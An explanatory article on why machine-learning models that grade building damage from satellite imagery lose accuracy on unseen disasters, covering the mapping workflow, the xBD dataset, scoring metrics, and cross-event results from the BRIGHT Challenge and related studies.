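# How damage-assessment models fail when the next disaster looks unlike the last

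## How a damage map is made and what the model learns from

Building damage assessment assigns a damage class to each building in a disaster area, using images taken after the disaster and often before it. Most of the images come from satellites, and the rest from aircraft and drones. Civil protection agencies and aid organisations use the resulting maps in the first days after an earthquake, storm, fire or flood, when ground teams have reached only part of the area. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have trained computer-vision models to assign these classes automatically. The models learn from images of past disasters in which people have labelled the damage. They are then used on a new disaster that nobody has labelled yet, where they can be much less accurate. The new disaster may be of another kind, in another country and photographed by a different satellite.

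### From the request to the map

The earthquakes of 6 February 2023 in southern Türkiye and northern Syria are a good case to follow because several mapping services later published their timetables. A magnitude 7.8 shock struck in the early morning, followed nine hours later by one of magnitude 7.5. More than 50,000 people died. According to The Conversation's *Earthquake in Turkey and Syria*, the Turkish disaster management authority AFAD requested activation of the International Charter Space and Major Disasters at 7:04 a.m. local time. Under this agreement, space agencies point their satellites at a disaster and share the images. The United Nations made the same request for Syria at 11:29.

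The International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Charter Activation Process* describes how a Charter request is handled. An authorised user phones a 24-hour operator, who checks the caller's identity and the request form. An emergency on-call officer then works out which satellites are available and suit the type of disaster, and sends the plan to the satellites' operators, who task them. According to the UK Space Agency's *The Disaster Charter at 20* (2020), a project manager then becomes involved.

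AFAD also turned to the Copernicus Emergency Management Service, the European Union's mapping service. National civil protection authorities can trigger it at any hour through a coordination centre in Brussels, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Manual for CEMS-Rapid Mapping Products* (2020). Pekel (2023) reports in *The Copernicus Emergency Management Service (EMS) On-demand Mapping* that the service was active within four hours and took on 20 areas with nearly four million people in them. It delivered its first damage grading, for Afşin, after 40 hours, and had delivered 53 maps by 10 February.

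The analysts' work probably takes up less than half of those 40 hours, and the rest is mostly waiting. According to webinar slides by Attilio Gambardella from about 2020, once a usable image arrives, the service takes two hours to produce a first estimate, seven to outline the affected area and ten to grade the damage. *The 2023 COPERNICUS Emergency Management Service On-Demand Mapping Earthquake Workshop* (Ceccato, Pekel and colleagues, 2024) records that the Brussels centre raised recent delays of 44 to 92 hours and was told of causes outside the analysts' control. Cloud and snow had hampered the work in Türkiye. In Afghanistan, the local building materials meant that analysts needed images with 30 cm pixels, which took days to obtain.

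Other organizations also make maps. The United Nations Satellite Centre, UNOSAT, gives UN agencies and member states a preliminary assessment and then a damage assessment, and it covered half of all Charter activations in 2023. The German Aerospace Center ran a web viewer for rescuers in Türkiye. *Using Earth Observation to Support First Aid Response in Crisis Situations* (Schneibel, Gähler and colleagues, 2023) reports that the center supplied almost 2,500 km² of satellite images covering 18 cities within eight days, and that its deliveries often take less than 12 hours from acquisition. Such mapping is common. *Missing Link*, published by heise online, counts more than 800 activations of the Copernicus mapping services since 2012, including 107 in 2023.

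People want different things from the maps. At the workshop that Ceccato and colleagues describe, the Brussels centre wanted an early sense of scale to help it make decisions about money and teams. AFAD's representative asked about damaged roads, which determine access, and about sites for temporary shelters. Weeks later, people can use the same kind of map to estimate debris and the cost of recovery. Sometimes a map is the only overview available. After a glacier collapse sent a flood down the valleys of northern Nepal on 26 August 2026, ESA's *Nepal flash flood imaged by satellites* (2026) described areas that the flood had cut off from rescuers. The European Commission's *The Copernicus Emergency Management Service maps flood damages in northern Nepal* (2026) appeared two days after the event. The workshop's participants took it as well known that satellite maps undercount damaged buildings,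 but they still wanted the maps because nothing else may exist in the first hours or days.

Human experts still make most of these maps by eye. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) calls the process slow, costly and hard to scale when several disasters strike at once, and that is the practical case for automation. In 2023 the German team had an automatic model based on the winning entry to xView2, a 2019 damage-mapping competition. Its output for Türkiye was quite precise in places, but viewing angles, weather and light varied too much across the whole area. Fresh snow had also fallen, and such models had been trained mostly on images without snow. The model produced only fragments of a damage map, so the team left them out of the viewer, and experts drew the four printed maps by hand.

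### What goes in and what comes out

A typical model takes two images of the same place, one from before the disaster and one from after. Many systems work in two steps. The first step finds the buildings in the earlier image, where they are still whole, and outlines each one to produce a footprint. The second step compares the two images inside and around each footprint and assigns a damage class. If a reliable map of footprints already exists, for instance from the volunteer project OpenStreetMap, it can replace the first step. Other models do both jobs in one pass. In a two-step system, a house that the first step misses receives no damage class, and a footprint that is a few metres off can cause the second step to classify the garden instead of the house.

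Schneibel and colleagues consider comparable images from before the disaster absolutely necessary for reliable grading. Cioppa and colleagues would treat them as optional, because disasters come without warning and a recent image of the right place often does not exist. Both seem right, because accurate grading can depend on earlier images that a service cannot count on having.

Researchers also disagree about what the task is, and Cioppa and colleagues sort the versions by their output:

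- Binary classification takes a small crop of the image and decides whether it contains a damaged building. An empty field and an intact house then get the same answer.
- Multi-class classification also works on crops, but gives each one of several damage grades.
- Semantic segmentation gives a class to every pixel, which locates the damage precisely but merges adjoining houses of the same class into one patch.
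- Instance segmentation outlines each building separately and grades it, at a higher cost in labelling.

Some researchers treat damage as an anomaly, a rare departure from a normal state. Cioppa and colleagues object that a disaster changes the whole scene, and that damaged buildings can outnumber intact ones in the worst-hit places. This objection is strong because a map matters most in those places.

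The images come in three main kinds. Optical satellite images are photographs in visible light, so cloud, smoke and darkness block them. Their smallest pixels are about 0.3 m in commercial images and 10 m in the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud, but their images are speckled, geometrically distorted and hard to interpret by eye. Drones fly low enough for pixels of a few centimetres and can photograph walls as well as roofs, but each flight covers little ground. The German team's drone images of Kirikhan had 2 cm pixels and covered 8.5 km².

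Pixel size limits what any analyst or model can grade. A house ten metres square fills 250,000 pixels at 2 cm, 400 at 50 cm and one at 10 m. A mapping contractor told the Copernicus workshop that ordinary satellite resolution is adequate for destroyed buildings, but that grading possibly damaged ones confidently needs pixels of 30 cm or less. Finer images tend to cover less ground. *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites* reports that radar imaged the entire affected area in the ten days after the Turkish earthquakes, while very-high-resolution optical images covered only 5.4% of it.

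### The xBD dataset

Most of the models in this field have learned from xBD, a collection of satellite image pairs that Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019), in *xBD*, assembled for the xView2 competition. It covers 19 events between 2011 and 2019, among them the Joplin tornado, Hurricane Harvey, the Mexico City earthquake, the Palu tsunami in Indonesia and several wildfires. There are 11,034 pairs of images, at about 0.5 m per pixel, with 425,368 buildings outlined in them. (The figure of 850,736 that the paper gives is exactly twice as large, presumably because it counts each building once in the earlier image and once in the later.)

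Annotators outlined the buildings on the image from before the disaster. Software then laid the outlines over the later image, and annotators gave each building one of four damage grades. A second round of annotators checked the grades for consistency. Experts from the California Air National Guard, NASA and the US emergency agency FEMA then inspected a random sample and found 2–3% of it mislabelled. The experts presumably looked at the same satellite images, so this low error rate would measure how consistently people applied the scale, not how often the grades matched the actual damage.

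The grades come from the Joint Damage Scale, which Gupta and colleagues designed so that one scale would serve for every hazard:

| Grade | What the annotator looks for |
|---|---|
| 0, no damage | No trace of water, burning, or harm to the structure or shingles |
| 1, minor damage | Part of the building burnt, water around it, a volcanic flow close by, bits of roof gone, or cracks |
| 2, major damage | A wall or roof partly fallen in, a volcanic flow encroaching, or water or mud all round |
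| 3, destroyed | Scorched, fallen in completely, wholly or partly under water or mud, or gone |

The scale's designers concede that making it this general adds some noise to the labels. Water around a house appears under both grade 1 and grade 2, so two careful annotators could grade the same flooded street differently. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that flood grades also depend on a building's surroundings, so training rewards a model for looking at them. The grades also differ from the ones responders are used to. Copernicus analysts mark buildings as destroyed, damaged or possibly damaged. "Possibly damaged" expresses an analyst's doubt more than a physical state, and it has no true counterpart in xBD.

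The buildings are also spread very unevenly across the grades. xBD has 313,033 undamaged buildings, 36,860 with minor damage, 29,904 with major damage and 31,560 destroyed. The remaining 14,011 have no grade, which *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* attributes to cloud or to gaps in the later image.

How the organisers divided the data matters more than any of this for judging published results. Dietrich and colleagues explain that the training, test and holdout sets were drawn at random from one group of disasters, in the proportions 80, 10 and 10. The organisers used a further set, from other disasters, only for training. Every disaster in the test set is therefore in the training set too. A model tested on an image of Hurricane Harvey has already been trained on hundreds of others from Harvey, often from the same suburbs and satellite pass, with the same light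 and style of roof. This in-domain test overstates the accuracy that a responder will get. A cross-event test requires an event holdout, meaning that researchers keep whole disasters out of training and test the model on those.

### Scoring a map

Suppose a model sorts 100 buildings into three damage classes, and people have given every building a reference label. The table shows an invented result.

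| | Model: intact | Model: damaged | Model: destroyed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: intact | 72 | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| Reference: damaged | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Reference: destroyed | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 76 | 18 | 6 | 100 |

Take the class "damaged". The model put 18 buildings in it, and 8 of them belong there, so its precision is 8/18, or 0.44. Of the 12 buildings that belong in the class the model found 8, so its recall is 8/12, or 0.67. A team that visits every flagged house feels low precision as wasted trips. Low recall means damaged houses that nobody visits. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

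F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives 0.53 for "damaged". The same calculation gives 0.92 for "intact" and 0.86 for "destroyed". Macro F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.77. Overall accuracy, the share of all buildings graded correctly, is 86%.

Suppose the model stops using the middle class and calls all 18 of those buildings intact. It now mislabels the 8 damaged buildings it had right but correctly labels the 8 intact ones it had wrong, so accuracy stays at 86%. The F1 for "damaged" falls to zero, and macro F1 drops to 0.59. Accuracy can therefore hide the complete loss of a class. The risk is large on xBD, where a program that labels every building "no damage" would be right about three times in four.

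The xView2 competition used a stricter average. Its score is

score = 0.3 × F1(localization) + 0.7 × F1(damage)

where the first term measures how well the model finds buildings and the second is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores of the four damage classes:

F1(damage) = 4 / (1/F1₀ + 1/F1₁ + 1/F1₂ + 1/F1₃)

If one class has an F1 close to zero, its reciprocal is very large and dominates the sum in the denominator, so the damage term is also close to zero, however good the other classes are. If the F1 is exactly zero, the damage term is zero. In the invented example, the harmonic mean over three classes then falls from 0.73 to 0.

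The simple baseline model that Gupta and colleagues published for competitors found fewer than one in 200 of the buildings with major damage, so its F1 for that class was 0.0094. The other classes scored 0.66, 0.14 and 0.47. The plain average of the four is 0.32 and the harmonic mean is 0.03. The choice of average can therefore change a model's overall score tenfold, and scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same average. The harmonic mean also makes comparisons between events less reliable, because when an event has only a handful of buildings in one class, the results for those few buildings can determine most of the score.

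Several other measures are common. Intersection over union is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover. Mean average precision, or mAP, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model finds, outlines and classifies buildings. Most models output a number for each building, and a threshold turns that number into a class. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen damaged building gets a higher number than a randomly chosen undamaged one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Cioppa and colleagues criticize AUC for this, because a service has to pick one threshold. But AUC is useful for diagnosis, because a model with a high AUC and a poor F1 on a new disaster still ranks the buildings well and only has its threshold in the wrong place. In a calibrated model, the numbers also match how often buildings are damaged, so 70% of the buildings that score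 0.7 are damaged.

### Four ways for a disaster to differ

Write x for the images of a building and y for its true damage class. The training data follow some joint distribution P(x, y), which fixes how often each combination of appearance and damage occurs. Domain shift means that the new disaster follows a different one. The joint distribution can be split in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x|y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

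and each of the four factors can change:

- P(x), the mix of images: snow lies on the roofs, and the training images were nearly all free of it.
- P(y), the share of each class: a tsunami washes away four houses in ten, whereas about one graded building in thirteen in xBD is destroyed.
- P(x|y), the look of a given class: a destroyed house is an outline of ash after a wildfire and a heap of concrete after an earthquake.
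- P(y|x), the meaning of a given look: an unbroken roof indicates a sound house after a windstorm, but after an earthquake it may be lying on top of collapsed floors.

The factors cannot all change independently, because P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y) must equal the same joint distribution. In label shift, the share of damaged buildings changes but each class looks as it did before. P(x) and P(y|x) then change too, so the probability that an ambiguous roof is damaged is different. This is the mildest kind of shift in one respect, because what the model has learned about how damage looks remains true, whereas that knowledge is out of date when P(x|y) changes. Real disasters usually combine several changes. The Turkish earthquakes brought snow, steep viewing angles and collapses that can be hard to see from above, and a low score after such an event is not enough to identify which change caused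 it.

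## Measured accuracy on disasters the model has never seen

Published accuracy figures for damage models usually come from a random split like xView2's, in which the test images show the same disasters as the training images. This gives a fair estimate of future accuracy if the images are independent draws from one distribution and the images the model is later used on come from that distribution too. *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection* (Benson and Ecker, 2020) pointed out that neither condition holds for disasters. xBD has thousands of images but only 19 events, and two images of the same event tend to be much more alike than images of different events.

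### What a random split lets a model learn

More than half of the building pixels in xBD's images of Hurricane Matthew are labelled "minor damage", which is true of no other hurricane or tornado in the dataset (Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan, 2024, *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset*). A model trained on some of these images could learn to recognise the event by its light, vegetation and roofs, and then grade every doubtful house as minor damage. It would often be right on the remaining images of Matthew, but this shortcut would be useless or harmful in the next hurricane. Training reinforces any cue that lowers the error, whether or not the cue has to do with damage. A random split can't show which kind of cue the model uses, because both kinds work equally well on the test images.

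An event holdout removes this shortcut if the events are separate. Gerard and colleagues mapped xBD's images and found that two of its disasters, the "SoCal fire" and the "Woolsey fire", are the same fire, which burned near Los Angeles in November 2018. They also found that the Joplin tornado, the Moore tornado and the Midwest floods struck places close together. In their own split, they put each of these groups entirely in either the training set or the test set. Earlier researchers had not done this, and the two 2020 studies described next both tested on the Woolsey fire after training on the SoCal fire, so they probably understate the loss of accuracy a little.

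Gerard and colleagues saw little sense in testing a model on wildfires if it had never trained on one, so they tried to keep each type of disaster in both the training and test sets. Their test therefore measures accuracy on new events, mostly of familiar types. Responders should expect lower accuracy on a type of disaster missing from the training data.

### The first measurements, 2020 to 2024

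Gupta and Shah (2020), in *RescueNet*, ran one of the first cross-event tests on xBD. They trained a network on the disasters that the xView2 organisers had used for both training and testing. They then tested it on 304 held-out image pairs from those disasters and on 6,369 pairs from other disasters, which the organisers had used only for training. The overall xView2 score was 0.66 on the first set and 0.50 on the second. The score for finding buildings fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, while the score for grading damage fell from 0.60 to 0.37. Apparently, intact houses in the pre-disaster images look similar enough from place to place, at half-metre resolution, for the model to find them.

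Benson and Ecker repeated the test on the same division of events with two stronger models: their own, built on the standard image-recognition network ResNet50, and Dual-HRNet, which had come fifth in the xView2 competition. Their own model scored 0.74 in-domain and 0.44 on unseen events, while Dual-HRNet scored 0.75 and 0.61. Anyone comparing the two on the usual in-domain benchmark would have had little reason to prefer Dual-HRNet, even though it did much better on unseen events.

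That division is a harsh test because it holds back almost half of the dataset. A real service would train on all its data and then face one new event. The closest imitation is to train 19 models, each with a different event left out, but Benson and Ecker judged that this would take too much computation. Instead, they made three smaller test sets of two or three events each and, for each set, trained on all the other events. The first model then scored 0.74 in-domain and 0.60 on unseen events, and Dual-HRNet scored 0.73 and 0.67, so the gaps were less than half their previous size.

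Training on more events evidently helped, though the types of disaster may matter more than the number. The harsher split puts all three of xBD's tornadoes in the test set, so the model trains on none. In the smaller tests, a model tested on one tornado had trained on the other two. The three smaller test sets together appear to cover the same eight disasters as the harsher one, so easier test events are unlikely to explain the improvement. Benson and Ecker also narrowed the gap further with two adaptation methods.

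These models had not won the competition, so Gerard and colleagues tested whether the winning entry was more robust. They retrained a single network from that entry, and a much simplified version of it, on their event-based split. Both did far worse overall than on the original split. Scores for finding buildings and for recognising undamaged and destroyed ones fell by only a few percentage points, but the score for minor damage fell by roughly 20% and the score for major damage by roughly half. The simplified version lacked most of the winner's hand-tuned settings and its scores fell just as far, which suggests that competition tuning wasn't the cause.

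### The BRIGHT Challenge

The 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, named after the dataset it used, tested many teams' models on the same unseen disasters under the same rules. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results. Each example pairs an optical image from before the disaster with a radar image from after it, both with pixels smaller than a metre. A model had to outline every building and classify it as intact, damaged or destroyed.

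The organisers divided the data into three parts:

- Training and validation: 3,029 image tiles with 244,976 buildings, from 14 events of seven types, with the labels released to the teams.
- In-domain test: 366 tiles with 32,840 buildings from the same 14 events, with hidden labels.
- Cross-event test: 426 tiles with 13,384 buildings from a 2025 wildfire in California and a 2025 hurricane in Jamaica, also with hidden labels.

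The competition opened on 25 March 2026. In the first phase, each team could submit results for the in-domain test up to 20 times a day, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. The second phase began on 8 May, when the organisers released the images of the two new disasters. Forty-six teams took part, and each had a week to make at most ten submissions. Only the second phase counted towards the final ranking.

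The measure was mAP, which penalises inaccurate outlines as well as wrong damage classes. It averages over ten levels of required overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0.50 to 0.95. Suppose a model grades a house ten metres square correctly but places the outline two metres too far east. The two squares share 80 m² and together cover 120 m², an overlap of 0.67, so the house counts as found at four levels and missed at the other six. An mAP of 0.18 therefore doesn't mean that the model got 18% of the buildings right, but the drop between two mAP scores on the same scale is still informative.

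| | In-domain test | Two unseen events |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the in-domain phase | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| Best team on the unseen events | – | 0.182 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.184 | 0.021 |

The team that led the first phase lost 87% of its score on the new disasters, and the other leaders of that phase lost at least 70%. Every team that ranked in both phases did worse on the new disasters than on the familiar ones. The order of the teams also changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.35 between the two rankings, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The first-phase ranking was therefore somewhat predictive of the second, but not enough to be a sound basis for choosing a model.

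Part of the fall could come from overfitting to the leaderboard. With 20 attempts a day, a team can keep whatever changes happen to raise its score on 366 particular tiles, and Chen and colleagues accept that some of this was unavoidable. But this is unlikely to be the main cause, because the organisers' baseline also lost 89% of its score on the new events. The baseline was Mask R-CNN, a standard object-outlining network, trained with default settings. It showed no sign of overfitting to the test tiles, scoring almost the same on the in-domain test (0.184) as on the validation tiles (0.185).

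The second-place team anticipated the drop in accuracy by running its own event holdout during development. Its mAP was 0.267 on an ordinary split and 0.148 on the event holdout. Its final score on the two new disasters was 0.181, so the ordinary split had overestimated the result by 0.086 and the event holdout had underestimated it by 0.033. This is one team and one pair of disasters, but it is direct evidence that a team can get a usable forecast of cross-event accuracy from data it already has. Chen and colleagues recommend that developers run event holdouts.

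The winning team, which scored 0.182, adjusted its system using the unlabelled images of the two test disasters. The rules allowed this, but a model applied exactly as trained would have scored lower. The "damaged" class was the hardest in the teams' development work but became the easiest for the leading teams on the new disasters, a change related to how many buildings each disaster damaged.

Two events are too few for a firm estimate, and Chen and colleagues call their findings indicative. The two disasters also differ from the training events in sensor, season and geography at once, so the accuracy gap combines the effect of a new disaster with that of new imaging conditions. The challenge therefore cannot show which of these changes caused the gap. This matters less to a responder than to a researcher, since a real disaster usually brings the changes together.

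### Unfamiliar events and difficult events

The BRIGHT Challenge results don't show how much of the drop in scores came from unfamiliarity, because nobody trained a model on labels from the California fire or the Jamaica hurricane for comparison. If those images are hard to grade, some of the drop would have happened anyway. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, researchers need to score models on the same event twice, once with part of it in the training data and once without.

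Dietrich and colleagues compared a network's accuracy on three disasters with and without other images of the same disaster in the training data. Their dataset, xBD-S12, covers 16 of xBD's disasters with free 10 m images from Europe's Sentinel satellites and merges the three grades of damage into one. They trained the same network once on the original xView2 split and once on the event-based split, which keeps all images of the three disasters out of training. Without those images, the overall score fell from 0.842 to 0.747 for the Santa Rosa wildfire and from 0.557 to 0.403 for Hurricane Matthew. It rose from 0.611 to 0.721 for the Guatemala volcano, but the 0.611 comes from only five image patches, all from difficult spots at the edges of lava streams.

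Unfamiliarity lowered the score by about 0.10 for the Santa Rosa fire and 0.15 for Hurricane Matthew. The gap between the two disasters was larger than either drop. A model trained without data from the fire scored higher on it than a model trained with data from Matthew scored on Matthew. On the other two held-out events, the scores were 0.616 for the Nepal floods and 0.336 for the Sunda tsunami. An average over unseen events can therefore be a poor forecast for any particular one.

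The 2023 earthquake in Türkiye gives a similar comparison with sharper images. In *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains*, Gençoğlu and Ekenel (2026) trained ChangeMamba, a recent and highly rated network for detecting change between two images, on xBD. It scored 0.781 on xBD's own test images and 0.252 on the earthquake. Unfamiliarity does not explain the whole drop, because the same network trained on images of the earthquake itself reached only 0.482 on the remaining ones. Some of that weakness must come from the small training set of 566 image pairs, and some from the earthquake data, in which nearly all building pixels are undamaged and the before and after images line up badly.

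The score of 0.252 is so low partly because the xView2 formula heavily penalises failure on a single damage class. The model found buildings in Türkiye well, with an F1 of 0.84. The formula gives this part a weight of 0.3, so it contributed 0.252, the entire score. The damage term was practically zero because the model recognised almost no minor damage, whereas a plain average of the F1 scores for the four damage classes would have been about 0.29. The model still did poorly on destroyed buildings, which matter most to a rescue team. F1 for that class was 0.87 on xBD, 0.67 on the earthquake after training on it, and 0.18 without that training.

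The same comparison gives a much larger difference for the 2022 floods in Pakistan. The network scored 0.805 after training on images of the floods and 0.296 after training on xBD. Even its F1 for locating buildings fell from 0.88 to 0.60. Labeling may account for some of the gap, because a different group labeled the Pakistan images and flood damage grades leave annotators much room for judgment. A model trained on that group's labels could also have learned how the group tends to grade damage.

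### Newer and larger models

The models of 2020 are old for this field, and newer ones may have reduced the problem. Dietrich and colleagues compared several designs on both splits of xBD-S12. The simplest was a U-Net, a 2015 network design that compresses an image into features and then expands them to label every pixel. They also tested two foundation models, Prithvi and DOFA. These are large networks that other groups had trained on vast numbers of unlabelled satellite images, hoping the learned features would be useful for many tasks.

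| Model | In-domain | Unseen events | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMamba | 0.800 | 0.655 | 0.145 |
| Prithvi, encoder frozen | 0.764 | 0.634 | 0.130 |
| U-Net, two-step | 0.761 | 0.710 | 0.051 |
| Simplified xView2 winner | 0.760 | 0.690 | 0.070 |
| DisasterAdaptiveNet | 0.734 | 0.636 | 0.098 |
| DOFA, encoder frozen | 0.723 | 0.533 | 0.190 |
| ChangeOS | 0.718 | 0.589 | 0.129 |

ChangeMamba was clearly the best model on familiar disasters but came third on new ones, where the plain U-Net was best. Dietrich and colleagues suspect that ChangeMamba, the more powerful network, memorised features of particular events and places, and that the U-Net had less capacity to do so. All four versions of the U-Net they tried beat ChangeMamba on unseen events, with the weakest scoring 0.687.

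The explanation deserves some caution because the overall score combines two tasks, finding buildings and grading their damage. On unseen events, ChangeMamba graded damage nearly as well as the U-Net (0.780 against 0.799) but was much worse at finding buildings (0.362 against 0.502). The gap in finding buildings accounts for about three quarters of the difference between their overall scores. At 10 m per pixel, a house may fill a single pixel, so finding it is hard for any model. A service with a reliable map of building footprints would not need the model to find buildings, and the two networks would then be nearly equal. Prithvi's loss is more worrying for such a service because most of it came from grading damage, where its score fell from 0.847 to 0.718.

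Dietrich and colleagues froze the foundation models' pretrained encoders and trained only a smaller decoder that turns the encoders' features into a map. They note that training the whole network might give better results but would take much more computing. Their test is therefore evidence against using foundation models with frozen encoders, but it doesn't show how well a fully fine-tuned model would do on the same split.

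They also tested whether pretraining helps when labels are scarce, which is when it should help most. They trained each model on one disaster and tested it on another of the same type. When trained on the Woolsey fire and tested on the Santa Rosa fire, Prithvi scored 0.725 and the U-Net 0.746, so pretraining did not help. When trained on Hurricane Michael and tested on Hurricane Matthew, Prithvi scored 0.271 and the U-Net 0.143. Pretraining nearly doubled the score, but neither model's map would be much use.

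Language may also make models more robust, because a description such as "a collapsed roof section exposing the interior" applies in any country. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Semantics*, wrote 20 such descriptions for xBD's four damage grades and 19 for BRIGHT's three classes. Their network compares each building with the descriptions as well as with labelled examples. It outperformed every other method they tested on both datasets. They then measured its mean average precision (mAP) on one large scene from each of two disasters missing from its training data, the 2011 Joplin tornado and the 2025 Eaton Fire in California.

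| Model | xBD in-domain | Joplin, unseen | BRIGHT in-domain | Eaton Fire, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-guided | 0.334 | 0.391 | 0.335 | 0.159 |
| HTC (images only) | 0.308 | 0.369 | 0.308 | 0.127 |
| ChangeMamba | 0.107 | 0.174 | 0.111 | 0.026 |

The language-guided model beat HTC, the strongest images-only model on both datasets, by about 0.03 on familiar disasters and by 0.02 to 0.03 on unseen ones. But on the fire it still scored less than half as high as it did in-domain. All three models did better on Joplin, an unseen disaster, than on the familiar ones, presumably because the damage is easy to see in optical images when a tornado flattens whole blocks.

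These results also qualify the lesson of the BRIGHT Challenge. The three models kept the same order on every test, so a very large in-domain difference, like the one between HTC and ChangeMamba, may still be informative. ChangeMamba probably scored low here largely because it labels pixels, and Yin and colleagues had to convert its output into separate buildings. In-domain scores seem least reliable for choosing among good models with similar scores, which is what developers mostly use them for.

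Gençoğlu and Ekenel tried to improve ChangeMamba with small changes to its training and structure. One version used a training objective that puts more weight on hard examples, and filters that suppress the background. It scored 0.788 on xBD, barely above the original's 0.781, but on the Pakistan floods it scored 0.566 instead of 0.296. A second version kept both changes and added a component that aligns the two images. It had the best xBD score of all, 0.792, but scored only 0.371 in Pakistan. A developer working only with xBD would have chosen the second version. The paper gives a single figure for each version, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of these results.

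### Other competitions, and which scores can be compared

Competition organisers have started to test routinely on new data. The 2025 data fusion contest of the IEEE Geoscience and Remote Sensing Society also used optical and radar images and unseen test data for its damage track, but it scored pixels instead of separate buildings. *Building-Guided Pseudo-Label Learning for Cross-Modal Building Damage Mapping* (2025) describes the winning entry. Three of its five authors were in the team of four that won the BRIGHT Challenge a year later. Their method includes further training on the test images. The repeat success is a small sign that skill at cross-event mapping carries over from one contest to the next.

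In 2025, the International Charter and the European Space Agency ran a competition that was closer to practice. The data came from the Charter's archive and, according to ESA's *AI challenge advances satellite based disaster mapping*, covered 13 sites in five major earthquakes, photographed by several satellites. The Charter's *Announcing the Launch of the AI Model Challenge for Disaster Response* describes an eight-week training phase with live scoring, followed by ten days on unseen data. One of the two sites in that final phase was Mandalay in Myanmar, where fewer than one building in 500 was damaged.

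The top four teams had final scores of 0.660, 0.647, 0.603 and 0.579, according to International Charter: Space & Major Disasters' *AI Model Challenge for Earthquake Response*. These are F1 scores averaged over sites, with the first phase weighted 40% and the second 60%. The announcement doesn't give separate scores for the two phases, so readers can't tell from it how much accuracy the models lost on the new sites. Ebel, El Baz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Earthquake Response*, give a higher overall F1 of 0.71 for the best model, perhaps because they averaged differently.

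It is tempting to line up 0.71 for earthquakes, 0.61 for Dual-HRNet on xBD and 0.182 for the BRIGHT winner, and to conclude that earthquakes are the easy case. The comparison is meaningless, because the tests differ in what they ask of a model and in how they score it:

| Test | Images | What the model must decide | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Shah; Benson and Ecker; Gençoğlu and Ekenel | Sharp optical | Four damage grades, by pixel | xView2 score, harmonic mean over four grades |
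| Dietrich and colleagues | Optical and radar, 10 m | Intact or damaged, by pixel | Same formula, harmonic mean over two classes |
| BRIGHT Challenge | Sharp optical before, sharp radar after | Outline and one of three classes for each building | mAP |
| Yin and colleagues | As BRIGHT, or sharp optical before and after | Outline and one of three or four classes for each building | mAP |
| Earthquake competition | Sharp optical | Damaged or undamaged | F1, averaged over sites |

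Merging classes raises a model's score because confusing minor damage with major no longer counts as an error. So the U-Net's 0.710 on blurred images is not evidence that it maps damage better than Dual-HRNet, which scored 0.61 on sharp ones. Scores on the same measure may not be comparable either. On BRIGHT images, the BRIGHT Challenge's first-phase leader scored 0.513 mAP and Yin and colleagues reported 0.335 mAP, but Yin and colleagues left out three of the events and tested on different tiles.

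Percentage losses are no safer to compare. The 87% loss in the BRIGHT Challenge and Dual-HRNet's 19% loss on the harsher xBD split come from measures that respond differently to the same mistakes. mAP penalizes an outline that is two metres off, even when the damage class is right. The xView2 damage term can drop to zero because of errors on a single rare class.

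## A different hazard or a different region

A tornado tears off roofs, while a flood can ruin a house and leave its roof untouched. Roofs also differ between countries, so a model that recognises storm damage well in Oklahoma may do poorly in Haiti. Responders know the hazard and the region almost at once, so these differences are the easiest to anticipate. Their separate effects are harder to estimate, because a new disaster often changes both and the published studies disagree.

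### What damage looks like from above

| Hazard | Cues in the image | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Missing shingles or roof sections, scattered debris, blue tarpaulins | A neighbour's debris beside an intact house |
| Wildfire | Ash where a house stood, blackened ground | Burnt ground around a house that survived |
| Flood | Water or mud around the building | An intact roof over a ruined interior |
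| Tsunami | Bare ground or mud where buildings stood | Debris washed in from elsewhere |
| Lava and other volcanic flows | Dark or grey material over the building | Houses at the edge of the flow |
| Earthquake | Rubble, broken roof outlines | Cracked walls, or collapsed floors under an intact roof |
| Explosion | Destruction that fades with distance from one point | Blown-out windows and damaged facades |

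The colour of damage changes from one hazard to another. *Multi-Hazard and Spatial Transferability of a CNN for Automated Building Damage Assessment* (Valentijn, Margutti and colleagues, 2020) compares houses in xBD's images of the Joplin tornado and the Nepal floods. As the damage grade rises, houses look browner in Joplin, because the wind has broken their roofs, and greener in Nepal, because of the water.

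Blue tarpaulins are typical of minor damage in Joplin. Tarps are a sign of repair, so they take time to appear. In the data that Valentijn and colleagues used, the median delay between the start of a disaster and the post-disaster image was 12 days. A model that relies on tarps could miss the same damage in an image taken the first morning after the disaster.

Flood damage is hard to detect from above because much of it is indoors. In *AB2CD*, Nitsche, Mukkavilli and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the winning xView2 design and found that it confused buildings destroyed by floods with unaffected ones. The timing of the image also matters, because the water may be visible for only a few days.

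After an earthquake, collapsed floors under an unbroken roof are hard to see because the upper storeys may drop nearly straight down. The building then differs from an intact one mainly in height, which shows only as a shorter shadow or, in a slanted view, a shorter wall.

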